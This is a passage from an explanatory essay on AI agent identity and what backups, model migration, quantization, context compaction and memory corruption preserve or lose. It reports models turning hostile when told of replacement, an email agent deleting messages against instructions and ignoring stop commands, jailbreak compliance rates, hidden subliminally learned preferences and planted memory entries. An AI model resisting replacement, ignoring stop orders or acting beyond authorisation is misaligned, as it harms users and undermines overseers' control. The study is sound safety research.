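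The effect of Wednesday's fault on the purchasing agent, restored on Thursday from Monday's backup, depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the weights, the fault did not affect it, because the weights were safe with the company that runs the model. If it is a persona, it came back intact. If it is one conversation, it lost everything after Monday evening. If it is all the running instances together, the fault removed one small part of it. Suppliers care mainly about the model with its memory and tools, since that combination has the information about their orders and the signing key.

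None of the six is much like a human self. An agent that lasts for a single conversation has little room to learn or grow, and a model running thousands of conversations cannot be aware of all of them at once.

*The Artificial Self* argues that what an AI takes itself to be matters for safety because it affects what the AI would do to preserve itself. An AI that identified with its weights might try to stop people from changing or deleting them. One that identified with its persona might try to get its prompts or transcripts into the next model's training data. A collective might sacrifice individual instances. Some of the most dramatic hostile behaviour in tests has come from models that learned a successor was about to replace their weights. An AI that identified with its lineage could regard such a replacement as similar to growing older.

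### Chalmers's threads

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, written after his paper on uploading, Chalmers argues that the interlocutor (whatever a user is talking to) is a virtual entity bound to a conversation's thread of memory. He has received hundreds of emails from people who believe a new AI entity has emerged from their conversations over weeks or months. They often name it, and he uses "Aura" as his example.

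In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) explains how Chalmers reaches this view by elimination. The interlocutor cannot be the weights, which are only numbers and do nothing until a machine computes with them. It cannot be a particular machine, because the service handles many chats on the same chips and can move a chat elsewhere without the user noticing. A better candidate is a virtual instance, a running copy of the model that different machines keep going at different times. But the service can also switch models mid-conversation, and this doesn't seem to destroy the interlocutor.

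The remaining candidate is the thread, a series of instances, each the successor of the one before. An instance is the successor of another if the service gives it the other's conversation history, including the latest input and output, as context. Strictly, a thread is made up of slices of instances, because an instance belongs to it only while processing a step of that conversation.

This definition applies easily to restores because it sets no limit on the time or distance between steps. If a user reloads a saved conversation a year later, the new instance is the successor of the last one, and the thread continues. If she goes back three turns and asks a different question, the instance at that point has two successors. This creates two threads with a shared beginning, like David Lewis's two roads that share a stretch before they part.

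Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it had the belief, whether or not it has any mental states, so he does not claim that an interlocutor has a mind. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat. Congdon complains that this makes the account too easy to satisfy, since most of the argument about threads would apply equally to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s.

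Congdon also questions whether threads have clear boundaries. Some versions of GPT-5 send different messages in a conversation to different internal models, which he treats as separate threads. By Chalmers's definition, though, the second model is the successor of the first because it receives the conversation history. Congdon then imagines two companies' models taking turns to write each token (a word or fragment of a word). He has not tried this but expects the text would still make sense. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. This makes little difference to a restore, which has to pass on the same text either way.

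Another of his examples is more troubling for the thread account. A user can tell a friendly assistant to play a villain, or to act as a programming tool that outputs only code. The conversation's history continues, but the assistant's quasi-beliefs and manner may change at once. The interlocutor has survived if memory is what matters, but it may not have if character matters more, as it seemed to for the relatives of dementia patients. Following the thread is a good way to tell which restored copy remembers a conversation, but that copy could still have the wrong character.

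### Birch's objection and the replies

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the feeling of talking to one lasting companion is an illusion. A service might process one step of a conversation in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, so that ten exchanges involve ten copies of the model in ten data centres. Only the text carries over from one step to the next. Birch allows that a model could have momentary mental states while producing a reply, but denies that these form a continuing mind.

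He compares the situation to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, each of whom reads the notes the last one left. Nobody would believe a doctor who claimed that handing over a full transcript meant the patient would still have the same doctor.

The distance between data centres matters only if the same physical thing has to persist, which many psychological theories of identity deny. Chalmers points out that an online shopping cart also runs on machines around the world, yet a shopper can add something to it today and find it there tomorrow. The comparison with doctors is harder to answer because, even if the text persists, text alone may not be enough to make it the same agent.

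In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that the second doctor has a different brain and past from the first. Two running copies of one model are more like a doctor and an exact duplicate of her, with the same memories and dispositions. If the duplicate took over, she would presumably be psychologically continuous with the first doctor.

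Keeling and Street concede that this reply has limits. A service may send hard questions to a large model and easy ones to a small one. Many models are also "mixtures of experts", in which different parts of the network handle different pieces of text. In either case, the successor is not an exact duplicate. Very similar models might be similar enough for the character to continue. If not, some chats would have a continuing character and others only the illusion of one, which is awkward for both sides.

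In their main argument, they avoid this problem by locating the character in the conversation rather than the model. The user predicts what the character will say, the model predicts the user, and both make themselves predictable to each other. The character emerges from this exchange, and the conversation's text records it. Several models can therefore take turns sustaining one character, and asking which model contains its mind would be a category error.

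Many things seem to have a character without having a mind, such as Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man talks to in the film *Cast Away*. To distinguish characters that have minds from those that don't, Keeling and Street rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every physical detail. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a "glider" is a shape that moves across the grid, and predicting its path is much easier than calculating every cell. Similarly, on Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour efficiently and reliably. Nobody could predict a chatbot's replies by tracking the activity in its chips, but someone who knows what the character believes and wants can predict them fairly well.

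Keeling and Street test this on two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. The queen's temper helps predict what happens in the game, but what the players themselves think and want predicts it better, so there are two minds at the table, not four. Keeling and Street argue that a chat with an AI has no such simpler explanation. They reject the idea that the user is only playing make-believe by herself, and the idea that the model has a mind but is playing a character without one.

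The argument depends heavily on Dennett's view, which Keeling and Street do not try to prove. They also take no position on whether characters are conscious. Chalmers observes that most philosophers do not think the right behaviour is enough for real belief. Someone who agrees with those philosophers can still accept that the character is a useful pattern, but the character would then be close to one of Chalmers's quasi-agents.

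If characters exist in conversations, a transcript preserves more of a character than the weights do. The user also helps sustain the character, so even a perfect restore might soon produce a different one if someone new takes over the conversation. Congdon makes a similar point about threads, which depend on the human continuing to play along.

### Which identities models accept

The experiments for *The Artificial Self* tested which of these identities a model would accept. A companion post, *Models differ in identity propensities* (2026), describes the method. The researchers gave a model one identity in its system prompt, then told it they might replace that identity with one from a list. The model had to give its reasons and then rate each possible switch. The researchers listed the identities in random order and labelled them with letters instead of names.

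The first experiment used seven identities and 15 models from six companies, ranging from a March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Each combination ran ten times. The scores below, on a scale from −2 to +2, are averages across the models and leave out each identity's rating of itself:

| Identity on offer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The weights | +0.59 |
| The same identity in different words | +0.58 |
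| A character, or stable pattern of dispositions | +0.58 |
| A competent professional, with little about the self | −0.02 |
| A member of a research collaboration | −0.81 |
| A list of rules and formatting instructions | −0.96 |
| The weights, with contradictions added | −1.72 |

Rewording the prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that the models were responding to meaning and not to particular phrases. GPT-5.2 was unusual in preferring the professional identity to the others (+1.15).

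The second experiment used 13 of the models and compared six identities that were all meant to be coherent: the conversation, the weights, the character, the lineage, the collective, and the model with its memory and tools. A seventh prompt identified the model only as an AI assistant with a certain name. Under this minimal prompt, 11 of the 13 models rated the character identity highest, with an average of 4.1 out of 5.

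However, models tended to prefer whichever of the six identities they had been assigned. They gave it an average rating between 4.49 and 4.96 and chose it first 75–96% of the time. With the minimal prompt, they preferred to switch 84% of the time. GPT-5.2 was again an exception, and never chose the collective identity first when assigned that identity.

The researchers also found that the identity on offer accounted for 22–55% of the variation in ratings, depending on the model, and the identity the model already had accounted for 15–55%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strong preferences whatever its prompt, whereas Grok 4.1 defended almost any identity it was given. An operator who changes the system prompt during a restore may therefore change what the agent takes itself to be, even if its weights and memory are untouched.

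An agent's approval of its current identity is also weak evidence that the identity makes sense. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a follow-up experiment, had five models rate several contradictory identities over 4,200 trials. The coherent version of each identity always scored higher on average than the contradictory one. But with all five models' results combined, models that started with a contradictory identity rated it highest on average in 36 of 48 set-ups. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this effect. In one trial, Grok criticised the contradictions in two other identities but said its own, equally contradictory identity had none. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its prompt, but sometimes argued that they were useful or set them aside as a test.

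These ratings measure models' stated preferences, and the models may have learned those answers in training. Anthropic, for example, encourages its models to express uncertainty about their own nature. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling an AI to identify with something else, such as its weights or its lineage, can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. It also reports that a user's assumptions about AI can affect how a model describes itself, even when the conversation is about something else. If these findings hold, a restored agent could have the same goals as before and still behave differently because a new prompt had changed its idea of what it was protecting.

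### Who may continue as the agent

An operator moving an agent to a new server needs a definition of identity, even though philosophers have not agreed on one. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) offers a working definition. It uses "identity" only in a functional sense and makes no claim about consciousness or personhood.

In their account, a persistent agent has three parts: a record of its identity (I), its private memory and unfinished work (M), and its body (B), which means its code, prompts, tools and policies. Everything else is replaceable and is not part of the agent. This includes the language model, even though its weights seem the most natural thing to back up, as well as the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), the host computer, and the channels through which people reach the agent.

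A move to new equipment counts as a pure migration only if the versions of I and B stay the same and the new memory, M, continues the old one in a way that someone can audit. M may grow, but repairs to M, or changes to I or B, need separate authorisation.

Thursday's restore from Monday's backup does not meet these conditions, because the agent's memory goes back to Monday instead of continuing from Wednesday. Someone could still authorise the restore as a repair, but the operator would have to declare it.

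Zhao and Zhao add three requirements. At most one cooperating copy may have the authority to act as the agent. Any capability lost in the move must be visible, so that a missing tool does not look like a change of identity. Labels from the new surroundings must not overwrite the agent's identity. When asked who it is, an agent in a fresh session may give the name of its software package or host computer. This is a real risk if models readily accept whatever is in their prompts.

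The migration itself has six steps:

1. Stop the old copy from taking on new work, and withdraw its authority.
2. Take a checkpoint.
3. Check the versions, hashes and history, and whether the new system can do what the agent needs.
4. Connect the new model, accounts and tools.
5. Load the saved identity, memory and body into fresh sessions.
6. Test the result, give it authority, and resume the unfinished tasks.

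Suppose someone copies the agent's whole directory to a second server and starts both copies. They have the same name, identification number and memories, so they would give the same answers to any question about their past. Under Nozick's closest-continuer theory, this would be a tie. Zhao and Zhao say that copying memory does not copy authority, so neither copy can establish its claim by resembling the original. A human custodian has to choose which one continues as the agent. The other can serve as a replica under an agreed policy, or become a descendant with its own identity and private memory.

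A counter called the epoch enforces the custodian's choice of which copy has authority. Each transfer of authority raises the epoch, and the software rejects actions from any process with an old one. If the first copy is running under epoch 8 and the custodian promotes the second, the second gets epoch 9, and components that check the number will reject the first copy's actions.

The epoch stops an old copy only where something checks it. Slack and Telegram don't, so a copy with working passwords could keep sending messages under the agent's name. To stop it, someone would have to revoke the passwords or make the outside service enforce the epoch. Between two servers, the system also relies on the judgement of the operator, who must confirm that no new copy is running before reactivating the old one. The software does not check this independently.

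The usual objection to Nozick's theory is that whether someone survives should not depend on whether a rival candidate exists. This objection is less serious here, because the contract determines which copy may act, not which one has survived. A company can authorise only one person to sign its cheques without denying that the others exist. But if the copies were conscious, choosing one would not settle what anyone owed the other.

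Zhao and Zhao tested the design on Enoch, their own open-source agent software. They moved one long-running agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code, then moved its chats from Slack to Telegram. The agent kept its identity record, memory, code version and 22 past task numbers.

A more controlled study sent small arithmetic tasks from Codex to an outside system called Muse and back. After one qualifying run, five round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs that stayed in one place. In another run, the researchers deliberately killed the program that was waiting for Muse's reply. The task resumed from its checkpoint and finished once, and the system rejected a late reply to the earlier request.

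A person supervised the whole study and relayed messages to Muse, and the results exclude an earlier pilot that had needed manual recovery. The tasks were also too simple to show whether an agent keeps its character when its model changes. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that different models can differ in wording, competence and style. They also did not run a live test against a detached copy with its own working passwords, where the contract is weakest.

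### Keeping the weights of retired models

A developer can promise to keep a retired model's weights instead of deleting them. *The Artificial Self* points out that a developer that archives retired models and interviews each one treats the model as the thing that matters. Archiving system prompts would imply a different view of what the AI is.

A promise to keep the weights protects only the first of the six candidates fully, and only if somebody also keeps software that can run them. For the others, the archive is useful but incomplete. It preserves much of a persona, since training builds many dispositions into the weights, but a persona that depended on a particular system prompt needs that prompt too. It preserves one member of a lineage, but whether the lineage continues depends on what the developer makes next. The collective of running instances ends when the service shuts down. The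 developer could later start new instances from the same weights, but they would have none of the old conversations.

An archive of weights contains no conversations and none of a particular agent's memory files. By Zhao and Zhao's definition, it contains no part of the agent. It is still useful for research, and *The Artificial Self* recommends giving researchers access to older weights, partly because they show how AI identities have changed between generations.

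The developer's archive and the chats a user has saved over months of talking to Aura preserve different things. If Aura is a conversation thread, the user could give the transcript to a newer model, and Aura would continue without the old weights. If Aura is a character that depended on the old model's habits, the newer model might remember every conversation and still not sound like Aura. Keeping both possibilities open would require saving the weights, the system prompt, any stored memory and the transcript, which different people usually hold.

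## How lossy restoration changes an AI agent's memories and values

A computer can copy Aura's weights, system prompt, stored memory and transcript exactly, but people often alter them to save space or money. They round the weights so that the model fits on a smaller machine, replace a long transcript with a summary, or give the old notes to a newer model. The restored agent usually still works well, so its users may not notice that its memories or values have changed.

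### Weights stored at lower precision

Developers usually publish a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization stores them less precisely to save memory. With 4 bits, a weight can have only 16 values (2⁴). Suppose these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, about 0.133 apart. A weight of 0.30 then falls between 0.200 and 0.333, and the software rounds it to 0.333, an error of 0.033. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, and the same weight becomes 0.302, an error about 17 times smaller. Real formats fit the levels to small groups of weights, often 64 at a time, but nearly every weight still changes slightly.

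A 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the size of the original and almost as capable, so most people who run a model on a laptop or phone use one. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether such copies of three small chat models still refused the same requests. Two of the models changed, one refusing more often and the other less often.

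Kaya gave Qwen2.5-3B the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. An AI judge rated the result harmful 18.0% of the time for the original and 24.2% for the 4-bit copy. Based on Kaya's own labels, the increase appeared larger, at 19.4 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from 6 to 33. In a test where the models wrote their answers from the start, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks, so its lower compliance doesn't simply mean it was safer.

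Kaya also tried other errors of the same size. Random noise and shuffled versions of the rounding errors changed the models in both directions, with an average effect close to zero. Doubling the real errors made the changes larger. Reversing them seemed to reverse the changes, although neither reversed result was statistically significant alone. So the changes came from the particular pattern of rounding, much as errors in a brain scan do more harm when they line up. With the errors halved, Llama predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original did but complied with jailbreaks 5.8 percentage points less often, a change that a developer who checked only the model's predictions would probably have missed.

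Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, studied how compression affects a harmless preference. They told one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer pandas, had it continue number sequences, and trained other copies on the numbers. These copies came to name the panda as their favourite animal, although pandas never appeared in their training data, an effect known as subliminal learning. Another set of copies learned the preference from ordinary text about pandas, and control copies were trained on numbers from a model that had not been told to prefer pandas. Masud and Shefa then compressed the models to 4 bits by two methods, HQQ and NF4, whose rounding errors differ in size by less than 4%.

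| How the copy was trained | Chance of answering "panda": 16 bits | 4 bits, HQQ | 4 bits, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from a panda-loving model | 53–56% | 61–67% | 28–30% |
| Text that mentions pandas | 51% | 50–52% | 51–53% |
| Numbers from a neutral model (control) | 17% | 17% | 18% |

HQQ strengthened the hidden preference, but NF4 reduced its lead over the controls to less than a third of its original size. The openly taught preference barely changed. Both quantization methods preserved more than 99% of the weight changes that training had made, so an engineer who compared only the weights would have concluded that the preference was intact. The experiment covered one preference in one model, with two training runs of each kind.

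Changes in refusals can be much larger than the ones Kaya found. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, writing quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. The two studies got different results for the larger Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's tests, a copy made with the AWQ method refused 23 points less often, but Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant change. The studies used different prompts and builds, and Kaya's results suggest that the build alone could make that much difference, since each build has its own rounding errors.

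An average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 compressed versions of them. On some tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased without significantly changing the overall score, because the switches cancelled out. They did not always cancel out within individual social groups, and bias grew by as much as 18.6% against some groups and shrank by as much as 14.1% against others. Answers the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change.

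Heavier compression more clearly increases stereotyping. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, asked three models 12,148 questions about people that gave too little information to answer, so the right answer was always "unknown". They then looked at the questions for which a model had given no stereotyped answers in five attempts before compression. At 4 bits, 2.2% to 5.6% of these questions drew at least one stereotyped answer, and at 3 bits, 6% to 21% did. Stereotyping on these questions could only increase because it started at zero, but the share of stereotyped answers across all questions also rose, from 17.5% at full precision to 24.2% at 3 bits. Mistral-7B developed the most new stereotypes at 4 bits, although its ability to predict text had suffered least.

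*QuantiBias* (2026) suggests that step-by-step reasoning partly protects a model against the increase in bias caused by compression. As compression of a 27-billion-parameter model increased to one bit per weight, the model's rate of endorsing biased statements rose from 4.2% to 7.8% when it answered directly, but only from 2.3% to 3.0% when it reasoned first.

The simplest remedy is to use 8 bits where memory allows. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change in overall compliance rate after correction for multiple tests, and none of Kadadekar's lost many of its refusals while its quality held steady. But only 7% to 35% of the answers from Kaya's 8-bit copies matched the original's word for word. At 4 bits, Kaya recommends comparing each copy with its original, because nothing in the study predicted which copies would change. *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a method for patching a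 model's safety behaviour after compression, but the owner would still have to compare the patched copy with the original.

### Instructions lost in a summary

When a long task fills the context, the agent's software usually uses a model to summarize the older text and replaces that text with the summary. Developers call this compaction. The agent then resumes from a lossy record of its own conversation, often without anyone asking for a restore.

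In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting her email. She sent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop, then ran to the computer and stopped it herself. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In a post that Willison quoted on his blog, Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction.

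The deletions are well documented, but the explanation that the agent lost Yue's first instruction is her own. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and said she might have missed one. Losing her first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

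Controlled studies show that the failure Yue described is common. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example very like hers, in which a summary leaves out "Don't act until I tell you to" and describes the task as deleting promotional email. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten messages. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the summaries in those tests kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints.

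*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a smaller loss, perhaps because it used the most capable agents and different tasks. Of three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The first compaction therefore removed about a third of the rules, while each later one removed only about 7% of those left on average, so a rule that survives the first has a good chance of lasting.

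Meanwhile, the agents' scores on their tasks hardly changed. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, six times more often than they dropped descriptions of what to build. A lost prohibition may go unnoticed until the agent violates it, while a missing requirement tends to show up in the finished program.

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from the more familiar problem of a model giving too little weight to an instruction that is still in a long context. A better model might pay more attention to a neglected instruction, but no model can follow one that is missing from its context. The paper proposes Constraint Pinning, which keeps the user's rules in the context whenever the agent makes a decision. *Lost in Context Compaction* similarly extracts the constraints and stores them separately from the summary,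 and this preserved most of them.

Developers can also shorten a context without rewriting it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test on programming problems in which software replaced old tool outputs with placeholders and left the other text unchanged. The agent solved as many problems as it did with summaries, at lower cost. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, saving the full conversation to a file before each compaction did not consistently beat ordinary summaries. An agent that has forgotten a rule may have no reason to open the file that contains it.

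### Incomplete and corrupted memory

Stored memory outlasts any one conversation, so a fault in it can affect an agent long after its cause has passed. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a review of 435 works, describes several such faults. Condensing an agent's notes can remove the exact date or account number that a later action needs, even if the notes still do well on tests of general recall. Search software can fetch a striking but irrelevant memory, or rank an old summary above fresh evidence because the summary matches the question more closely.

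An agent with out-of-date memories can do worse than one with no memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports this result in tests of memory systems that only added entries, once some of the earlier facts had reversed. Agents stayed accurate when the system withdrew entries that newer ones contradicted.

Condensing can also give a memory more authority than it should have. Suppose a supplier tells the fictional purchasing agent that small orders need no approval. The agent correctly notes that the supplier said so. Later, its software shortens the note to "small orders need no approval", which reads like company policy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this "authority collapse" and reports that it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

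A false entry planted in an agent's memory looks like any other. It may have no effect for weeks, then change what the agent does when nobody remembers the conversation it came from. A backup copies the false entry along with the true ones, and checking the backup's hash won't reveal it. Restoring a backup from before the tampering removes the entry, but also everything the agent has legitimately learned since. Deleting only the entry may not be enough, because the agent may already have used it in summaries and plans.

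To repair such damage, the operator needs a record of where each memory came from and what the agent later derived from it. Ding and colleagues found that researchers have worked more on storing and retrieving memories than on correcting them, and described rollback as the rarest capability.

### Moving a persona to another model

When an operator moves an agent to a different model, even flawless notes may not preserve its character, because the new model may interpret them differently. How a model acts on a description such as "warm but direct" depends a great deal on the habits it already has. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions that many users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, although GPT-5 did better on benchmarks.

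Some of an agent's character may never have been in its notes. The subliminally trained copies in Masud and Shefa's experiment had a preference that existed only in their weights. If an operator gave such a copy's notes to another model, that model wouldn't acquire the preference unless the copy had written it down. But a developer who trains a new model on the old model's output might pass on preferences that nobody chose.

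When Zhao and Zhao moved their agent from Codex to Claude Code, its records survived, but its model changed from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5 at the same time as its harness, so the move could not have shown which change caused any difference in behaviour. Zhao and Zhao consider an agent's ability to state its identity weak evidence that it still has the same character, since it may only be reading its file. Their software treats the old transcript as evidence rather than memory, so a habit visible only in the transcript does not carry over unless someone records it.

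An operator can reduce the loss by recording the agent's character in more detail, with examples of how it handled difficult requests, and by comparing the old and new versions before retiring the old one. Fu and colleagues found that telling a model which personality to adopt made its questionnaire answers more robust. This shows only that a model can follow a description, and the description may leave out what users valued most.

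### Why lost values can be harder to repair than lost facts

Suppose a faulty restore makes the purchasing agent forget a supplier's address. The agent discovers the gap when it tries to place an order, and it looks the address up because it still wants the order to arrive. Now suppose the restore preserves every address but makes the agent care less about whether suppliers are honest. Nothing seems to be missing. Even if the agent read an old description of its values, it would need a reason to prefer them to its current ones, and it would use the changed values to judge whether the change matters.

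An agent can also miss a false fact. If the restore changed the address instead of deleting it, the agent would have no gap to notice, but the parcel would come back and the agent would still want to know why. A changed value produces no similar evidence except other people's complaints, and the agent can learn from those only if it cares about them.

An agent has more than one value, and the undamaged ones may help repair the others. An agent that is still honest might report that an old rule no longer seems important to it. One that still accepts its operator's authority might let the operator restore the rule. The most dangerous values to lose are therefore those that make an agent report problems and accept correction, and a small change to them may matter more than a large change to its sense of humor.

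In the experiments on AI identity, models tended to prefer whichever identity their prompt had assigned them. This gives the argument some support, but only indirectly, because the experiments changed prompts rather than damaging a backup, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed when its assigned identity was contradictory.

The danger would be smaller if models stored their values redundantly, so that minor damage rarely changed them. Some values seem robust. The openly taught liking for pandas survived both methods of 4-bit compression, and compression changed fewer than 1% of answers in one test where Hua and colleagues' models were almost certain of their answers. Fu and colleagues gave a 60-item Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire to six models and their compressed versions. Nine of the twelve 4-bit copies had the same personality type as the original. This test is coarse, though, because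 every model and copy was classified as one of only two of the sixteen possible types.

Refusal seems less robust. Earlier research, which Kaya summarises, found that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer and on a single direction in the model's internal activity. In Kadadekar's tests, that direction remained almost unchanged in every copy, including those whose refusals had collapsed. A model can therefore clearly represent a value internally without reliably acting on it. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) argues that ordinary disturbances, such as rounding or hardware faults, may be enough to weaken safety behaviour.

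So redundancy seems to depend on the value, and perhaps on how the model learned it. Hua and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression also damaged factual recall, and none of these studies directly compared the loss of values with the loss of facts, so the evidence does not show that a lossy restore is more likely to damage values. The reason to worry more about values is that the agent would find damage to them harder to notice and correct by itself.

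### Spreading an identity over several stores

In *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, Menon (2026) proposes storing an agent's identity in several places, so that losing one does not destroy it. The idea comes from the case of Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who could not form new memories but still responded to music and took part in religious services. Menon argues that Jimmie's identity survived because it also rested on his skills, emotions and relationships, whereas most agents depend on a single store of memories. The proposal concerns consistent behaviour, and Menon does not claim that agents are conscious.

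Menon calls each store an "anchor" and proposes six files, which would hold the agent's character and values, its experiences, the procedures it has learned, notes on what matters most, its relationships, and a short list of values and habits to compare its behaviour with. If one anchor supplies a share w of the agent's identity, and its loss weakens the others by a total of d, then at least 1 − w − d of the identity should remain. With six equal anchors that don't affect one another, losing one leaves 5/6, or about 83%. If its loss also takes five percentage points from each of the other five, the minimum falls to about 58%.

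Nobody has measured these quantities for a real agent. The formula assumes that the anchors contribute separately to the agent's behaviour, which Menon acknowledges is untested. The released software, soul.py, has files only for identity and experiences, and Menon describes the full design as "undemonstrated". For now, the case for six anchors rests on argument and an analogy with human patients.

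The anchors may also not be independent. All six are text files that the same model has to read, so a badly compressed model could misapply all of them. A single fault in the software that updates the files could damage several at once. Dividing an identity among files also doesn't duplicate it, so if only one file describes the agent's relationships, losing that file loses the description.

Repeating the most important values in two files would help, because a mismatch would show that one of them had changed, though not which one. An agent with altered values might pick the wrong version, so the operator would need to keep a copy that the agent cannot edit. Menon also suggests detecting drift by measuring the distance between hashes of the agent's behaviour at different times. An ordinary hash changes completely with any change in the data, so this method needs a hash function that gives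 similar outputs for similar behaviour.

*Lost in Context Compaction* tested a much simpler form of separate storage, which keeps the user's constraints where the summariser cannot rewrite them. This saved most of the instructions that summaries would have dropped. It works because an instruction such as "ask before deleting" fits in a sentence. Much of an agent's character may be too complex to write down so briefly.

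## Secret keys after a damaged or a perfect restore

A secret key is much easier to write down than a personality. A typical key has 256 bits, which take the same space as 32 letters of text, but every bit has to be right. A woman who misremembers a few details of her wedding still remembers it, and a purchasing agent that has become less charming can still buy paper. But if one bit of the agent's signing key is wrong, suppliers will reject everything it signs.

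An error rate that barely affects a memory can therefore ruin a key. Suppose a restore gets each bit right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all 256 bits of a key are right is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77%. If the restore gets each bit right 99% of the time, the chance falls below 8%.

### Repairing a damaged key

The owner of a damaged key can try to guess the original. If one bit has flipped and she doesn't know which, there are 256 candidates, and she can check each against her public key. With two flipped bits there are 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 candidates, and with ten there are about 3 × 10¹⁷. A computer that tests a million candidates a second would get through all of them in a thirtieth of a second for two flipped bits, but would take nearly 9,000 years for ten.

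A damaged key is much easier to recover if the owner knows which bits are in doubt. If ten bits are unreadable but the other 246 are certain, she has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates to test. A restore that marks its gaps is therefore much more useful here than one that fills them with plausible guesses. The owner must also be able to test candidates without a limit on attempts. If the damaged secret is the password to an account that locks after five wrong attempts, even 256 candidates are too many.

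Engineers usually prepare for damage in advance. A checksum, a short value much like a hash, can show that stored data have changed but not which bits are wrong. An error-correcting code stores enough extra information to repair the damage. The simplest such code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. If 1% of stored bits are wrong, the vote gives the wrong value for only about 0.03% of the key's bits, and the chance of recovering the whole key rises from 8% to 93%. With five copies of each bit, it is 99.7%. Practical codes need less space, but someone must still add the redundancy before the damage happens, and the codes can fail if one fault hits many neighbouring bits.

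Some secrets vary slightly every time anyone measures them. Two scans of the same iris, for example, never match perfectly. In 2004 the cryptographers Yevgeniy Dodis, Leonid Reyzin and Adam Smith proposed fuzzy extractors, which turn such noisy readings into exactly the same key each time. A three-bit example shows how one common design works:

1. The first reading is 101. The software picks 000 or 111 at random, say 111, and stores the difference, 010, which has a 1 wherever the two disagree.
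2. A later reading comes out as 100, with the last bit wrong. Flipping the bit that the stored difference marks gives 110.
3. A majority vote corrects 110 to 111.
4. Flipping the marked bit again gives 101, the original reading, which the software then converts into a key.

Tolerating errors reduces secrecy. Anyone who sees the stored difference can narrow the first reading from eight possibilities to two, 101 or 010. Real systems therefore need readings with far more unpredictable detail than the key itself. They also can't distinguish an honest error from a good imitation. A woman planning for her own restoration could derive a key from her answers to a hundred private questions. A copy of her with a few false memories could still recover the key, but so might a sister who knew most of the answers.

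### Random numbers that repeat

A perfect restore leaves every bit of the key intact but can still expose it, because signing and encryption often rely on random numbers that must never repeat. A computer's random number generator calculates its output from a pool of unpredictable data in memory, and a full snapshot of a virtual machine (a simulated computer) includes that pool. If someone starts the machine twice from one snapshot, and nothing new enters the pool before the generator runs, it produces the same "random" numbers both times.

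Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that this happened in widely used software. They opened a web browser in a virtual machine, took a snapshot, and visited a secure website, then restored the snapshot and visited a different one. Browsers of that period typically chose a random secret to protect each connection. In all three trials, on both Windows and Linux, Firefox sent the two sites the same secret unless the user moved the mouse enough to add new randomness. The owner of either site could then have decrypted the user's traffic with the other. Security experts had been advising people to browse in virtual machines because restoring a clean snapshot removes malicious software.

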